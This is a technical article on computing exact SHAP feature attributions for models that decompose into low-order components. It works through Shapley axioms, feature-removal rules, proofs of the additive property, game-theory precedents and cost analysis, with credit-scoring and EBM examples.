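# Exact polynomial-time SHAP values for models with a known low-order functional decomposition

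## Shapley values and models built from small components

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the input variables, or features, that produced it. Each feature receives a signed number, and the numbers usually sum to the difference between the prediction and some reference output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular family of attribution methods based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In general, the work of computing exact SHAP values doubles with every added feature. But many models are sums of pieces that each use only a few features. Hu and Wang (2023) proved in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* that the SHAP values of such a model are the sums of the SHAP values of its pieces, provided that the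 rule for removing features meets two conditions.

Explaining a declined loan is one use of attribution. Under US credit regulations, a lender that declines an application must either give the applicant clear reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated customer records to predict the probability of default from ten features, and set the refusal threshold at 0.25. One applicant had a predicted probability of 0.294. They compared this applicant with a reference point in the accepted region, which had every feature at its 75th percentile and a default probability of 0.016.

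The model's log-odds for the applicant and the reference point differ by 3.241. The Shapley rule assigned 1.928 of this difference (about 60%) to credit age, the time since the applicant's first loan or card, and 1.010 (about 31%) to the number of credit inquiries in the past twelve months. Credit-card inquiries over 24 months received 0.186. The three features that record overdue payments received exactly zero because the applicant and the reference point had the same values for them. The remaining four features together received 0.117.

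If the model were a sum with one term per feature, we could measure each feature's contribution without Shapley's rule by switching the feature from its reference value to the applicant's value and recording the change in the prediction. When features interact, that change can depend on the order of the switches. For example, suppose a short credit history raises the predicted risk more for someone with many recent inquiries than for someone with none. The change due to credit age then depends on whether the number of inquiries has already switched to the applicant's value. Shapley's rule averages each feature's change over every possible order.

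### The Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features. A coalition is a subset $S$ of $N$ whose features are treated as present, with all others treated as removed. A value function $v$ gives the model's output $v(S)$ for each coalition. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is the change in output from adding it, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the extra profit the company makes when they join the colleagues already there.

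The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that lack it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights look arbitrary until one writes the same quantity as an average over orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

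Here $\pi$ runs over all $p!$ orders of the features, and $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in $\pi$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the counting argument that shows the two forms agree. The features before $i$ are exactly the coalition $S$ in $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$ and the remaining features in $(p-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. Dividing this count by $p!$ gives the weight of $S$. With three features, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3.

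Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference in value between having all features present and having none. Symmetry gives equal shares to two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom gives a share of zero to a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero. Linearity requires each feature's share under the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its shares under each.

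### Three ways to remove a feature

All four axioms concern the value function $v$, which a trained model does not come with. The model needs a number for every input, so removing a feature has no meaning until someone chooses a rule for filling in the missing value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, stress the importance of this choice, since different rules produce very different attributions for the same prediction. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not determine which rule to use, because each rule defines its own $v$ and the attributions are unique only for a given $v$.

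Three rules matter most. Here $x$ is the input being explained, $x_S$ contains its values on the coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of removed features.

Baseline SHAP, the rule in the loan example, gives removed features the values of one fixed reference point $z$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,z_{\bar S}).$$

Each coalition requires one evaluation of the model, and nothing has to be estimated. The difficulty is choosing $z$. For example, Sarpong and Commey consider the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the reference point $(0,0)$, each feature receives 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With the reference point $(1,0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both answers are correct for their reference points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which uses baseline SHAP to pick candidate reasons for a refusal,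 cautions that attributions adding up exactly does not establish that the reference point was appropriate.

Marginal SHAP replaces the single reference point with an average. The removed features vary according to their own joint distribution, whatever values the present features have:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

In practice, one takes the removed features' values from each row of a dataset and averages the results. Marginal SHAP values are therefore averages of baseline SHAP values, with each row serving once as the baseline. Some authors call this interventional SHAP.

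Conditional SHAP also averages, but over the distribution of the removed features given the values of the present ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

This version keeps to realistic combinations of values, whereas the other two may evaluate the model on a heavy person with a very low body mass index. However, the conditional distributions are hard to estimate, and correlated features share credit. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model uses body mass index and ignores weight, weight can still receive credit because learning a person's weight shifts the conditional expectation.

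The three rules coincide in special cases. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conditional and marginal value functions are equal when the features are independent, and that for a linear model the marginal value function equals the baseline one with $z$ set to the feature means. Features in real data are seldom independent, so for most purposes the three rules are different methods.

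SHAP terminology varies between papers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defined it with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, which turns the conditional value function into the marginal one. The same paper introduced "Kernel SHAP" as an estimation procedure that evaluates $v$ on a sample of coalitions, fits a weighted linear regression to the results, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. Most later authors use the name in that sense. Hu and Wang, however, use "kernel SHAP" to mean the marginal value function, so their theorems about it apply to marginal SHAP and not to the regression. Marginal SHAP is a safer name for the value function, and KernelSHAP for the estimator.

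### Why direct computation fails

Whichever rule one picks, the Shapley formula requires $v(S)$ for every coalition, and $p$ features form $2^p$ coalitions. The loan model's ten features form 1,024, which is manageable, but twenty features form 1,048,576 and thirty form 1,073,741,824. At a million model evaluations per second, baseline SHAP for one prediction would take about a second with 20 features, 18 minutes with 30, and nearly 13 days with 40. Marginal SHAP multiplies these times by the number of rows in the average.

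Nair and colleagues describe the computation as tractable up to about 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey give the same practical limit. Faster hardware helps little, since doubling the speed allows only one more feature. A better general algorithm is also unlikely to help because, as Chen and colleagues note, computing Shapley values is NP-hard in the general case, and no polynomial-time solution is known for such problems. Handling more features therefore means either accepting some error or exploiting something known about the model.

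Permutation sampling takes the first approach. It draws $m$ random orders instead of using all $p!$ and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. The estimate is unbiased but varies from run to run. Its standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

### Models as sums of components

The second way starts from the form of the model. A functional decomposition writes the model as a sum of components, each of which depends on a subset of the features:

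$$f(x)=\sum_{v\subseteq N}f_v(x_v).$$

(As a subscript, $v$ stands for a subset of features; with a coalition in brackets, as in $v(S)$, it is still the value function.) A component with one feature is a main effect, and a component with two or more is an interaction. The order of a component is the number of features in it. Consider a model with five features:

$$f(x)=2x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5.$$

It has a main effect $2x_1$ of order 1, an interaction $x_1x_2$ of order 2, and an interaction $x_3x_4x_5$ of order 3. The other 29 subsets of the five features contribute nothing.

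The order of a model is the order of its largest necessary component, so this model has order 3. Without the word "necessary", every model would have order $p$, because any model can be written as one component that contains every feature. The term $x_3x_4x_5$ is necessary because it cannot be written as a sum of functions of two features each. We can show this by adding up a function's values at the eight corners where each of the three features is 0 or 1, with a plus sign when the number of ones is odd and a minus sign when it is even. Any sum of functions that each ignore one of the three features gives zero, because each function's corner values cancel in pairs, but $x_3x_4x_5$ gives 1.

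The order of a model is a fixed number, but its decomposition is not unique. The first two terms of the example can merge:

$$2x_1+x_1x_2=x_1(x_2+2).$$

The main effect of $x_1$ has moved into the interaction, and every prediction is the same as before. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, work out the general pattern for products of two features. Applied to the example, it reads

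$$2x_1+x_1x_2=-\alpha\beta+(2+\beta)x_1+\alpha x_2+(x_1-\alpha)(x_2-\beta)$$

for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The choice $\alpha=0$, $\beta=-2$ gives the merged version above. The choice $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ gives $2x_1+x_2+(x_1-1)x_2$, in which $x_2$ has acquired a main effect that the original formula lacked. Yes-or-no features behave no better: a model that consists of a single AND interaction is identical to one with two main effects minus an OR interaction. A reader who takes the components at face value could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Extra constraints, such as those of functional ANOVA, can single out one decomposition.

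The ambiguity in the decomposition does not affect the SHAP values of the whole model, because each of the three value functions depends on the model only through its outputs, which are the same under every decomposition. Any correct method that works from the components must therefore return the same totals whichever decomposition it starts from.

The three features in the component $x_3x_4x_5$ form eight coalitions, however many features the model has. Direct computation on a thirty-feature model would go through about a billion coalitions, which differ mostly in features that this component does not use. The question is whether knowledge of the components can replace the $2^p$ evaluations.

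## Why the attributions of the components add up

Knowing the components makes the $2^p$ evaluations unnecessary if removing features from the whole model gives the same result as removing them from each component separately and adding the results. This depends on the removal rule, and Hu and Wang state two conditions that the rule must meet. The conditions compare the value functions of different models, so let $c(f,S)$ be the value of coalition $S$ under model $f$. The letter $v$ will denote only the set of features in a component.

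### Two conditions on the removal rule

The additivity assumption concerns sums of models:

$$c(f_1+f_2,S)=c(f_1,S)+c(f_2,S).$$

Removing some features from the sum of two models must give the same number as removing them from each model and adding the results.

The dummy assumption concerns a component $f_v$ that depends only on the features in $v$:

$$c(f_v,S)=c(f_v,S\cap v).$$

A component's value must not depend on whether features it does not use are present. For example, the component $x_3x_4x_5$ must have the same value when features 1, 2 and 3 are present as when only feature 3 is.

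These assumptions are easy to confuse with Shapley's linearity and dummy axioms because their names are similar. The assumptions govern how to turn a model into a game, meaning a complete list of coalition values, while the axioms govern how to divide that game among its players. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, keep the two questions apart by taking a value function as given and leaving the choice of it to a separate literature.

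The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms for every value function, including those that violate Hu and Wang's dummy and additivity assumptions. Neither assumption implies the other. If we define a coalition's value as the square of the model's output, with removed features at their reference values, the dummy assumption holds but additivity fails, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. In conditional SHAP, additivity holds because conditional expectations add, but the dummy assumption can fail, because a feature that a component does not use can still change the component's value by carrying information about the features it does use.

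Baseline SHAP satisfies both assumptions. Its value function $f(x_S,z_{\bar S})$ is the model's output at the point that takes the features in $S$ from the input $x$ and the rest from the reference $z$. The additivity assumption holds because the output of a sum of models at any point is the sum of their outputs. The dummy assumption holds because $f_v$ uses only the features in $v$, and $S\cap v$ determines which of those come from $x$ and which from $z$. The sets $S$ and $S\cap v$ therefore give $f_v$ the same inputs.

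Marginal SHAP also meets them, because its value function is an average of baseline value functions, one for each row of data. Both equations hold for every row, so they still hold after averaging. The features don't need to be independent, because marginal SHAP averages over the same rows with the same weights for every coalition, whatever values the present features have.

### The proof by orderings

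Let $\phi_i(f)$ be the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the model $f$. Hu and Wang's Proposition 1 is that if $f=\sum_v f_v$ and both assumptions hold, then

$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{v:\,i\in v}\phi_i(f_v).$$

This is the additive property. Each term on the right is a Shapley value in a game whose only players are the features in $v$. In a model with only main effects, the sum for feature $i$ has a single term. The feature's baseline SHAP value is $f_i(x_i)-f_i(z_i)$, and its marginal SHAP value is $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$ over the data.

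The proof starts from the Shapley value as an average over orders. By the additivity assumption, $c(f,S)=\sum_v c(f_v,S)$ for every coalition. In any order of the features, the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the whole model is therefore the sum of its marginal contributions to the components. Averaging over all $p!$ orders gives

$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{v}\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[c(f_v,\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-c(f_v,\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

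Shapley's linearity axiom gives the same result directly, since the whole model's game is now a sum of component games. But each component game still has all $p$ features as players.

Under the dummy assumption, the value of $f_v$ for a coalition depends only on which members of $v$ the coalition contains. If $i$ is not in $v$, its marginal contribution to $f_v$ is therefore zero in every order, and the component drops out of the sum for $i$. If $i$ is in $v$, its marginal contribution depends only on which other members of $v$ come before it, so we can delete the remaining $p-|v|$ features from the order.

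After this deletion, each order of the members of $v$ arises from the same number of full orders, $p!/|v|!$. The average over all $p!$ orders therefore equals the average over the $|v|!$ orders of $v$, which is the Shapley value in the small game. For instance, with three features and $v=\{1,2\}$, the orders 123, 132 and 312 reduce to 12, and the orders 213, 231 and 321 reduce to 21.

Conitzer and Sandholm make the same argument in their 2004 paper on games among software agents, *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership*. Hu and Wang prove the step differently, by counting coalitions.

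### The proof by counting

Choose a feature $i$ in $v$ and a set $u$ of other members of $v$. Many coalitions $S$ satisfy $S\cap v=u$, one for each way of adding features from outside $v$. By the dummy assumption, feature $i$ makes the same marginal contribution to $f_v$ in all of them, so we can pool their weights. The proposition follows if the pooled weight equals the weight of $u$ in a game with $|v|$ players:

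$$\sum_{S:\,S\cap v=u}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}=\frac{|u|!\,(|v|-|u|-1)!}{|v|!}.$$

A coalition of size $n$ in this sum contains $n-|u|$ features from the $p-|v|$ outside $v$, so there are $\binom{p-|v|}{n-|u|}$ coalitions of that size. Multiplying this number by the weight and rearranging the factorials turns the left side into

$$\frac{(p-|v|)!\,|u|!\,(|v|-|u|-1)!}{p!}\sum_{n=|u|}^{p-1}\binom{n}{|u|}\binom{p-n-1}{|v|-|u|-1}.$$

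The remaining sum equals $\binom{p}{|v|}$, by a form of Vandermonde's identity. Both count the ways to choose $|v|$ places from a row of $p$. The sum groups these choices by $n$, the number of places before the $(|u|+1)$th chosen one. For each $n$, there are $\binom{n}{|u|}$ ways to choose the earlier places and $\binom{p-n-1}{|v|-|u|-1}$ ways to choose the later ones. Summing over $n$ counts every choice once. Substituting $\binom{p}{|v|}=\frac{p!}{|v|!\,(p-|v|)!}$ and cancelling gives the right side of the claim.

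This restates the ordering argument. The chosen places are the positions of the members of $v$ in a full ordering of the features, and the place used for grouping is the position of feature $i$.

The smallest interesting case has $p=3$, $v=\{1,2\}$ and $i=1$. The coalitions without feature 1 are $\emptyset$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weights sum to 1/2 for the coalitions without feature 2 ($\emptyset$ and $\{3\}$) and to 1/2 for those with it ($\{2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$), which matches the weights of a two-player game.

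Adding a fourth feature changes the weights of individual coalitions but not the pooled weights. Coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 now have weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The coalitions without feature 2 are $\emptyset$, $\{3\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, and their weights sum to $1/4+1/12+1/12+1/12=1/2$, as before.

 

With additivity alone, the SHAP values are still sums over components, but every component game has $2^p$ coalitions, so splitting the model multiplies the number of coalitions by the number of components. For the five-feature example $2x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5$, direct computation involves 32 coalitions, and the split would involve 32 for each of three components, or 96. The dummy assumption reduces the component games to 2, 4 and 8 coalitions, or 14 in all. Without additivity, the dummy assumption would not reduce the number of coalitions in this example, because the model as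 a whole uses all five features.

### Different decompositions, same totals

Hu and Wang note that the proposition applies to any decomposition, including those that do not satisfy the constraints of functional ANOVA. The proof requires only that the components sum to $f$ and that each depends only on its own features. Each feature's total attribution is therefore the same for every decomposition.

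The first two terms of the example, $2x_1+x_1x_2$, show how the pieces rearrange themselves. Take the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=4$ and the reference point $z_1=1$, $z_2=2$. For a component $g$ with two features, the baseline SHAP value of feature 1 averages two changes, one with feature 2 removed and one with it present:

$$\phi_1(g)=\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,z_2)-g(z_1,z_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,x_2)-g(z_1,x_2)\bigr].$$

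For $g=x_1x_2$ this is $\tfrac12(6-2)+\tfrac12(12-4)=6$. The main effect $2x_1$ adds $6-2=4$, for a total of 10. The same calculation gives the following values for three ways of writing the model, with the main effect's part first and the interaction's second.

| Decomposition | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+x_1x_2$ | $4+6=10$ | $0+4=4$ |
| $x_1(x_2+2)$ | $0+10=10$ | $0+4=4$ |
| $2x_1+x_2+(x_1-1)x_2$ | $4+6=10$ | $2+2=4$ |

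The totals in every row sum to 14, which is the model's output at the input (18) minus its output at the reference point (4). A constant term would not change these totals because it cancels from every marginal contribution.

The parts do change from row to row. Half of feature 2's attribution comes from a main effect in the last decomposition, and none of it does in the others. Anyone who reports how much of a SHAP value is due to interactions therefore has to specify the decomposition, even though the SHAP value does not depend on it.

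A valid decomposition must also match the model at every point where the value function evaluates it, including mixtures of input and reference values that may never occur in the data. If two features are equal in every row of a dataset, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ agree on all the data. For the input $(1,1)$ and the reference point $(0,0)$, however, baseline SHAP gives each feature 1/2 under the first function, but gives feature 1 the full attribution of 1 under the second. The attributions differ because the first function is 0 at the mixed point $(1,0)$ and the second is 1.

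### The same result in game theory

Both steps of the proof come from Shapley's 1953 axioms. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* lists three: symmetry, additivity, and what is often called the carrier axiom. Modern accounts usually list four because they split the carrier axiom into efficiency and the dummy axiom.

Let $w(S)$ be the value of coalition $S$ in any game with $w(\emptyset)=0$. A carrier is a set $T$ of players for which $w(S)=w(S\cap T)$ for every coalition $S$. The carrier axiom requires the shares of the players in $T$ to sum to $w(T)$. The set of all players is always a carrier, so the axiom implies efficiency. If $T$ is a carrier and $j$ is a player outside it, then $T\cup\{j\}$ is also a carrier and has the same value. The shares in the two sets must therefore have the same sum, so $j$ receives zero.

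The carrier equation, $c(f_v,S)=c(f_v,S\cap v)$, is the dummy assumption in different notation. It means that $v$ is a carrier of the component's game. For Shapley, this was a property that a game might or might not have. Hu and Wang made it a requirement on the removal rule, which must give every component a game carried by the component's own features.

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, used this additivity to compute Shapley values. They argued that a concept of fairness is itself somewhat unfair if applying it takes a supercomputer, and they set out to measure how hard various concepts are to compute. Their players are the nodes of a graph with a weight on each edge, and a coalition's value is the total weight of the edges inside it. For example, the players could be cities dividing the income from the highways that connect them. The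 Shapley value gives each city half the income from each of its highways.

Their proof also pools weights by coalition size. Among $n$ cities, the coalitions of size $k$ that contain both ends of a highway have a combined weight of $\frac{k-1}{n(n-1)}$, and summing from $k=2$ to $n$ gives 1/2. The result extends to groups of $m$ players that earn income only when all are present, with each member receiving $1/m$ of that income. Mayer and Wüthrich derive the same 1/2 share for value functions with at most pairwise terms.

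Deng and Papadimitriou also show that a game with a short description can have Shapley values that are hard to compute. In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition has value 1 if it holds more than half of them and 0 otherwise. A list of $n$ numbers describes the game completely, but computing its Shapley values is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The graph game is easy because its value is a sum of terms that each involve only a few players, whereas the value of the majority game is not such a sum.

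A graph edge is still a very restricted component, since its value is zero unless both ends are present. A model component such as $x_1x_2$ generally has a non-zero value even with one or both features removed. Conitzer and Sandholm's games allow for this. Their agents face several separate issues, such as tasks that each require particular skills, and a coalition's value is the sum of its values on the issues. An issue "concerns only" a set $C$ of agents if a coalition's value on that issue depends only on which members of $C$ it includes. The value can depend on those members in any way, and the sets for different issues can overlap.

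Their result is Hu and Wang's proposition for games, including its computational benefit. Their lemmas match the two steps of the proof. The first step is that the Shapley value of the whole game is the sum of the Shapley values for the issues, and the second is that agents outside $C$ drop out of an issue's game. They conclude that computing one agent's share takes time proportional to the sum of $2^{|C|}$ over the issues.

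*Marginal Contribution Nets* (Ieong and Shoham, 2005) replaced the tables with rules. A rule adds a fixed amount to the value of every coalition that fits a pattern. Suppose one rule adds 5 when players $a$ and $b$ are both present, and another adds 2 when $b$ is present. The pair is worth 7. The first rule contributes 2.5 to each player's Shapley value and the second contributes 2 to $b$'s, so the totals are 2.5 for $a$ and 4.5 for $b$.

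Patterns can also require a player to be absent. If a rule adds 6 when $a$ is present and $b$ is absent, then $a$ receives 3 and $b$ receives −3. In half of the orders, $a$ arrives first and adds 6, which $b$ then removes. In the other half, $b$ arrives first and the rule never applies.

Such rules can handle some large components with little computation. Consider a game with $n$ players in which every non-empty coalition is worth 1. This game does not break down into smaller games, so Conitzer and Sandholm's method needs a table of $2^n$ values. Ieong and Shoham need only $n$ rules: one adds 1 if the first player is present, the next adds 1 if the second is present and the first absent, and so on. Their method computes Shapley values in time proportional to the length of the rules. The figure $2^{|v|}$ therefore comes from treating a component as a black box, and knowing more about its form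 can reduce it. Ieong and Shoham also point out that a game can have several decompositions that give the same Shapley values but require different amounts of computation.

By 2005, game theorists had the additive property, the reduction to small games and the resulting savings in computation. Hu and Wang cite Shapley but none of the three later papers, and their proposition adds little to the mathematics of games. They contribute the link from models to games. The earlier papers begin with a game that is already a sum, whereas a trained model becomes a game only through a removal rule, which may not preserve the sum. Hu and Wang identify two conditions under which it does, and observe that baseline and marginal SHAP satisfy both while conditional SHAP does not.

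Conitzer and Sandholm assume that every coalition's value can be looked up in a table. For a model, we have to compute those values by evaluating the components, which adds to the running time.

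## Computing SHAP one component at a time, and what it costs

The additive property turns one large Shapley calculation into several small ones. For baseline SHAP, with input $x$ and reference point $z$, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the components $f_v$ and the features that each one uses, leaving out any constant.
2. Evaluate each component on its $2^{|v|}$ coalitions. For a coalition $u$ of features in $v$, this means computing $f_v(x_u,z_{v\setminus u})$.
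3. Apply the Shapley formula to these values, with the features in $v$ as the only players.
4. For each feature, add up its shares from all the components that contain it.
5. Check that the totals sum to $f(x)-f(z)$.

The five-feature model $f=2x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5$ outputs 24 at the input $x=(3,2,2,3,2)$ and 4 at the reference point where every feature equals 1, so the SHAP values must sum to 20.

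The component $2x_1$ is 2 without feature 1 and 6 with it, so feature 1 receives 4. The component $x_1x_2$ is 1 with neither feature, 3 with only feature 1, 2 with only feature 2, and 6 with both. Feature 1 therefore receives $\tfrac12(3-1)+\tfrac12(6-2)=3$, and feature 2 receives $\tfrac12(2-1)+\tfrac12(6-3)=2$.

The component $x_3x_4x_5$ has eight coalitions:

| Features present | none | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
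|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The three-player weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 give

$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(2-1)+\tfrac16(6-3)+\tfrac16(4-2)+\tfrac13(12-6)=\tfrac{19}{6},$$

$$\phi_4=\tfrac13(3-1)+\tfrac16(6-2)+\tfrac16(6-2)+\tfrac13(12-4)=\tfrac{14}{3}.$$

Feature 5 has the same input and reference values as feature 3, and the product treats them alike, so it also receives 19/6. Step 4 adds up the columns:

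| Component | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 4 | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 3 | 2 | – | – | – | 5 |
| $x_3x_4x_5$ | – | – | 19/6 | 14/3 | 19/6 | 11 |
| SHAP value | 7 | 2 | 19/6 | 14/3 | 19/6 | 20 |

The calculation took 14 component evaluations, against 32 evaluations of the whole model, each of which computes all three components.

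The check in step 5 also works for each component. Each row must sum to that component's change between $z$ and $x$, so a row with the wrong sum shows where the error is. If $f(x)$ and $f(z)$ come from the model's own prediction function, the check on the total also catches a component missing from the list, unless that component has the same value at both points. Neither check catches a share assigned to the wrong feature, because swapping the 3 and the 2 in the second row, for example, would leave the row sum and the total unchanged.

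### Formulas for one and two features

For components with one or two features, steps 2 and 3 reduce to the formulas used above. A main effect contributes $f_i(x_i)-f_i(z_i)$ to its feature's SHAP value, which is $b_i(x_i-z_i)$ if the effect is linear with coefficient $b_i$. A pairwise component contributes to each feature the average of two changes, one with the other feature removed and one with it present.

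Nair and colleagues reach this average without starting from Shapley's axioms. They draw a rectangle whose opposite corners are the declined applicant and the accepted reference point. Two of its sides show the effect of changing the first feature, one for each value of the second feature. These two effects are equal unless the features interact, in which case the natural choice is to average them.

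For a product $b\,x_ix_j$, the average for feature $i$ simplifies to

$$\phi_i=b\,(x_i-z_i)\,\frac{x_j+z_j}{2}.$$

The feature's own change is multiplied by the midpoint of the other feature. In the example, feature 1 gets $(3-1)\times\frac{2+1}{2}=3$ from $x_1x_2$, as before.

Marginal SHAP replaces each value at the reference point with an average over the data. A main effect contributes $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. A pairwise component $f_{ij}$ gives feature $i$

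$$\phi_i(f_{ij})=\tfrac12\bigl[f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\mathbb{E}f_{ij}(x_i,X_j)-\mathbb{E}f_{ij}(X_i,x_j)-\mathbb{E}f_{ij}(X_i,X_j)\bigr].$$

The last average takes both features from the same row of data, so it depends on how they vary together. For the product $x_ix_j$, with feature means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, the formula works out to

$$\phi_i=\tfrac12(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j+\mu_j)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

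The first term is the baseline SHAP value with the feature means as the baseline. The second is a correction that is the same for every input and is zero when the features are uncorrelated. Even for a simple product, then, baseline SHAP computed at the means can differ from marginal SHAP.

### How the cost grows

The algorithm evaluates component $f_v$ on $2^{|v|}$ coalitions, so the total number of component evaluations is

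$$\sum_v 2^{|v|}.$$

One pass produces the SHAP values of all the features, because the features in a component share its coalition values. If the model contains every possible component up to order $K$, the total is $\sum_{k=1}^{K}\binom{p}{k}2^k$. For a fixed $K$ this is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $K$, so doubling a large number of features multiplies the cost by about $2^K$. The cost is exponential in the order. For thirty features, it grows as follows:

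| Highest order | Components | Component evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 465 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 4,525 | 34,280 |
| 4 | 31,930 | 472,760 |
| 5 | 174,436 | 5,032,952 |

Direct computation requires about 1.07 billion coalitions, whatever the model's order. Comparing coalition counts understates the reduction in work, because each evaluation of the full order-2 model computes all 465 components.

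Working one component at a time saves less computation when there are few features. Nair and colleagues count eight evaluations for each group of three features in a model made of such groups. Their loan model has ten features, which gives 120 groups and 960 evaluations, compared with 1,024 coalitions for the direct method. Most of the benefit then comes from each component taking less computation to evaluate than the full model.

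A single large component can also make SHAP values slow to compute, even if all the other components are small. Adding one component with 20 features to the thirty-feature pairwise model raises the count from 1,800 to 1,050,376.

The totals are the same for every decomposition, so we can choose one that needs fewer evaluations. If all the features of one component also belong to another, we can merge the two and skip the smaller one's coalitions. Writing $2x_1+x_1x_2$ as $x_1(x_2+2)$ cuts the five-feature calculation from 14 evaluations to 12. Merging the thirty main effects into pairs would cut 1,800 evaluations to 1,740. These reductions are small, and merging hides the main effects, which people usually want to see.

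### Models that come as a list of components

Step 1 requires no work if the model was a sum of small components from the start. The oldest family of this kind is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which has only main effects:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

The link function $g$ converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the components add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log-odds. The algorithm computes SHAP values for the sum on the right-hand side, before any conversion to a probability. Converting first would lose the additive form, because the probability is a nonlinear function of all the components together. Nair and colleagues recommend explaining refusals in log-odds, the scale on which developers typically fit these models.

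GA2M adds two-feature components to a GAM, one for each selected pair of features. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of GA2M in the open-source library InterpretML. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes a training procedure that cycles through the features, improving one main effect at a time in very small steps, and then detects useful pairs automatically. Each trained component is stored as a lookup table, and the model makes a prediction by adding up the matching entry from each table.

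InterpretML's *EBM Internals* has a small example of this, with three training rows. Each row has a country, a number and an outcome: Peru, 7 and 450; Fiji, 8 and 550; Peru, 9 and 350. The fitted model has an intercept of 450. Its country table has values of 84.55 for Fiji and −42.28 for Peru, and its number table has values of 42.28 for 7, 15.45 for 8 and −57.72 for 9.

To explain the second row with the third as the reference point, we subtract table entries. The SHAP values are $84.55-(-42.28)=126.83$ for country and $15.45-(-57.72)=73.17$ for the number. They sum to 200, the difference between the two predictions. For marginal SHAP over the three rows, the table entries are already the SHAP values, because each table averages to zero over the data.

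EBMs usually have few pairs. By default, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* uses 0.9 times as many pairs as features. A thirty-feature model would have 27 of the 435 possible pairs, so its SHAP values would take $60+108=168$ component evaluations. The software also accepts larger components. An example in InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* fits the pairs first, measures the strength of every possible three-feature interaction in what remains unexplained, and keeps the ten strongest. These ten components would add 80 evaluations.

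Neural networks can have the same form. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs, so it is a GAM with networks as its main effects. GAMI-Net also has networks for selected pairs of features.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) uses one shared network for all the pairs, with a short learned vector for each pair so that the network can treat them differently. The model predicted insurance claims on a widely studied French motor dataset more accurately than the other neural networks tested, so a low-order model can be competitive on at least this tabular dataset. The network applies an output function after adding up its pairs, so here too the algorithm explains the sum before that function is applied.

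### Averaging over a background sample

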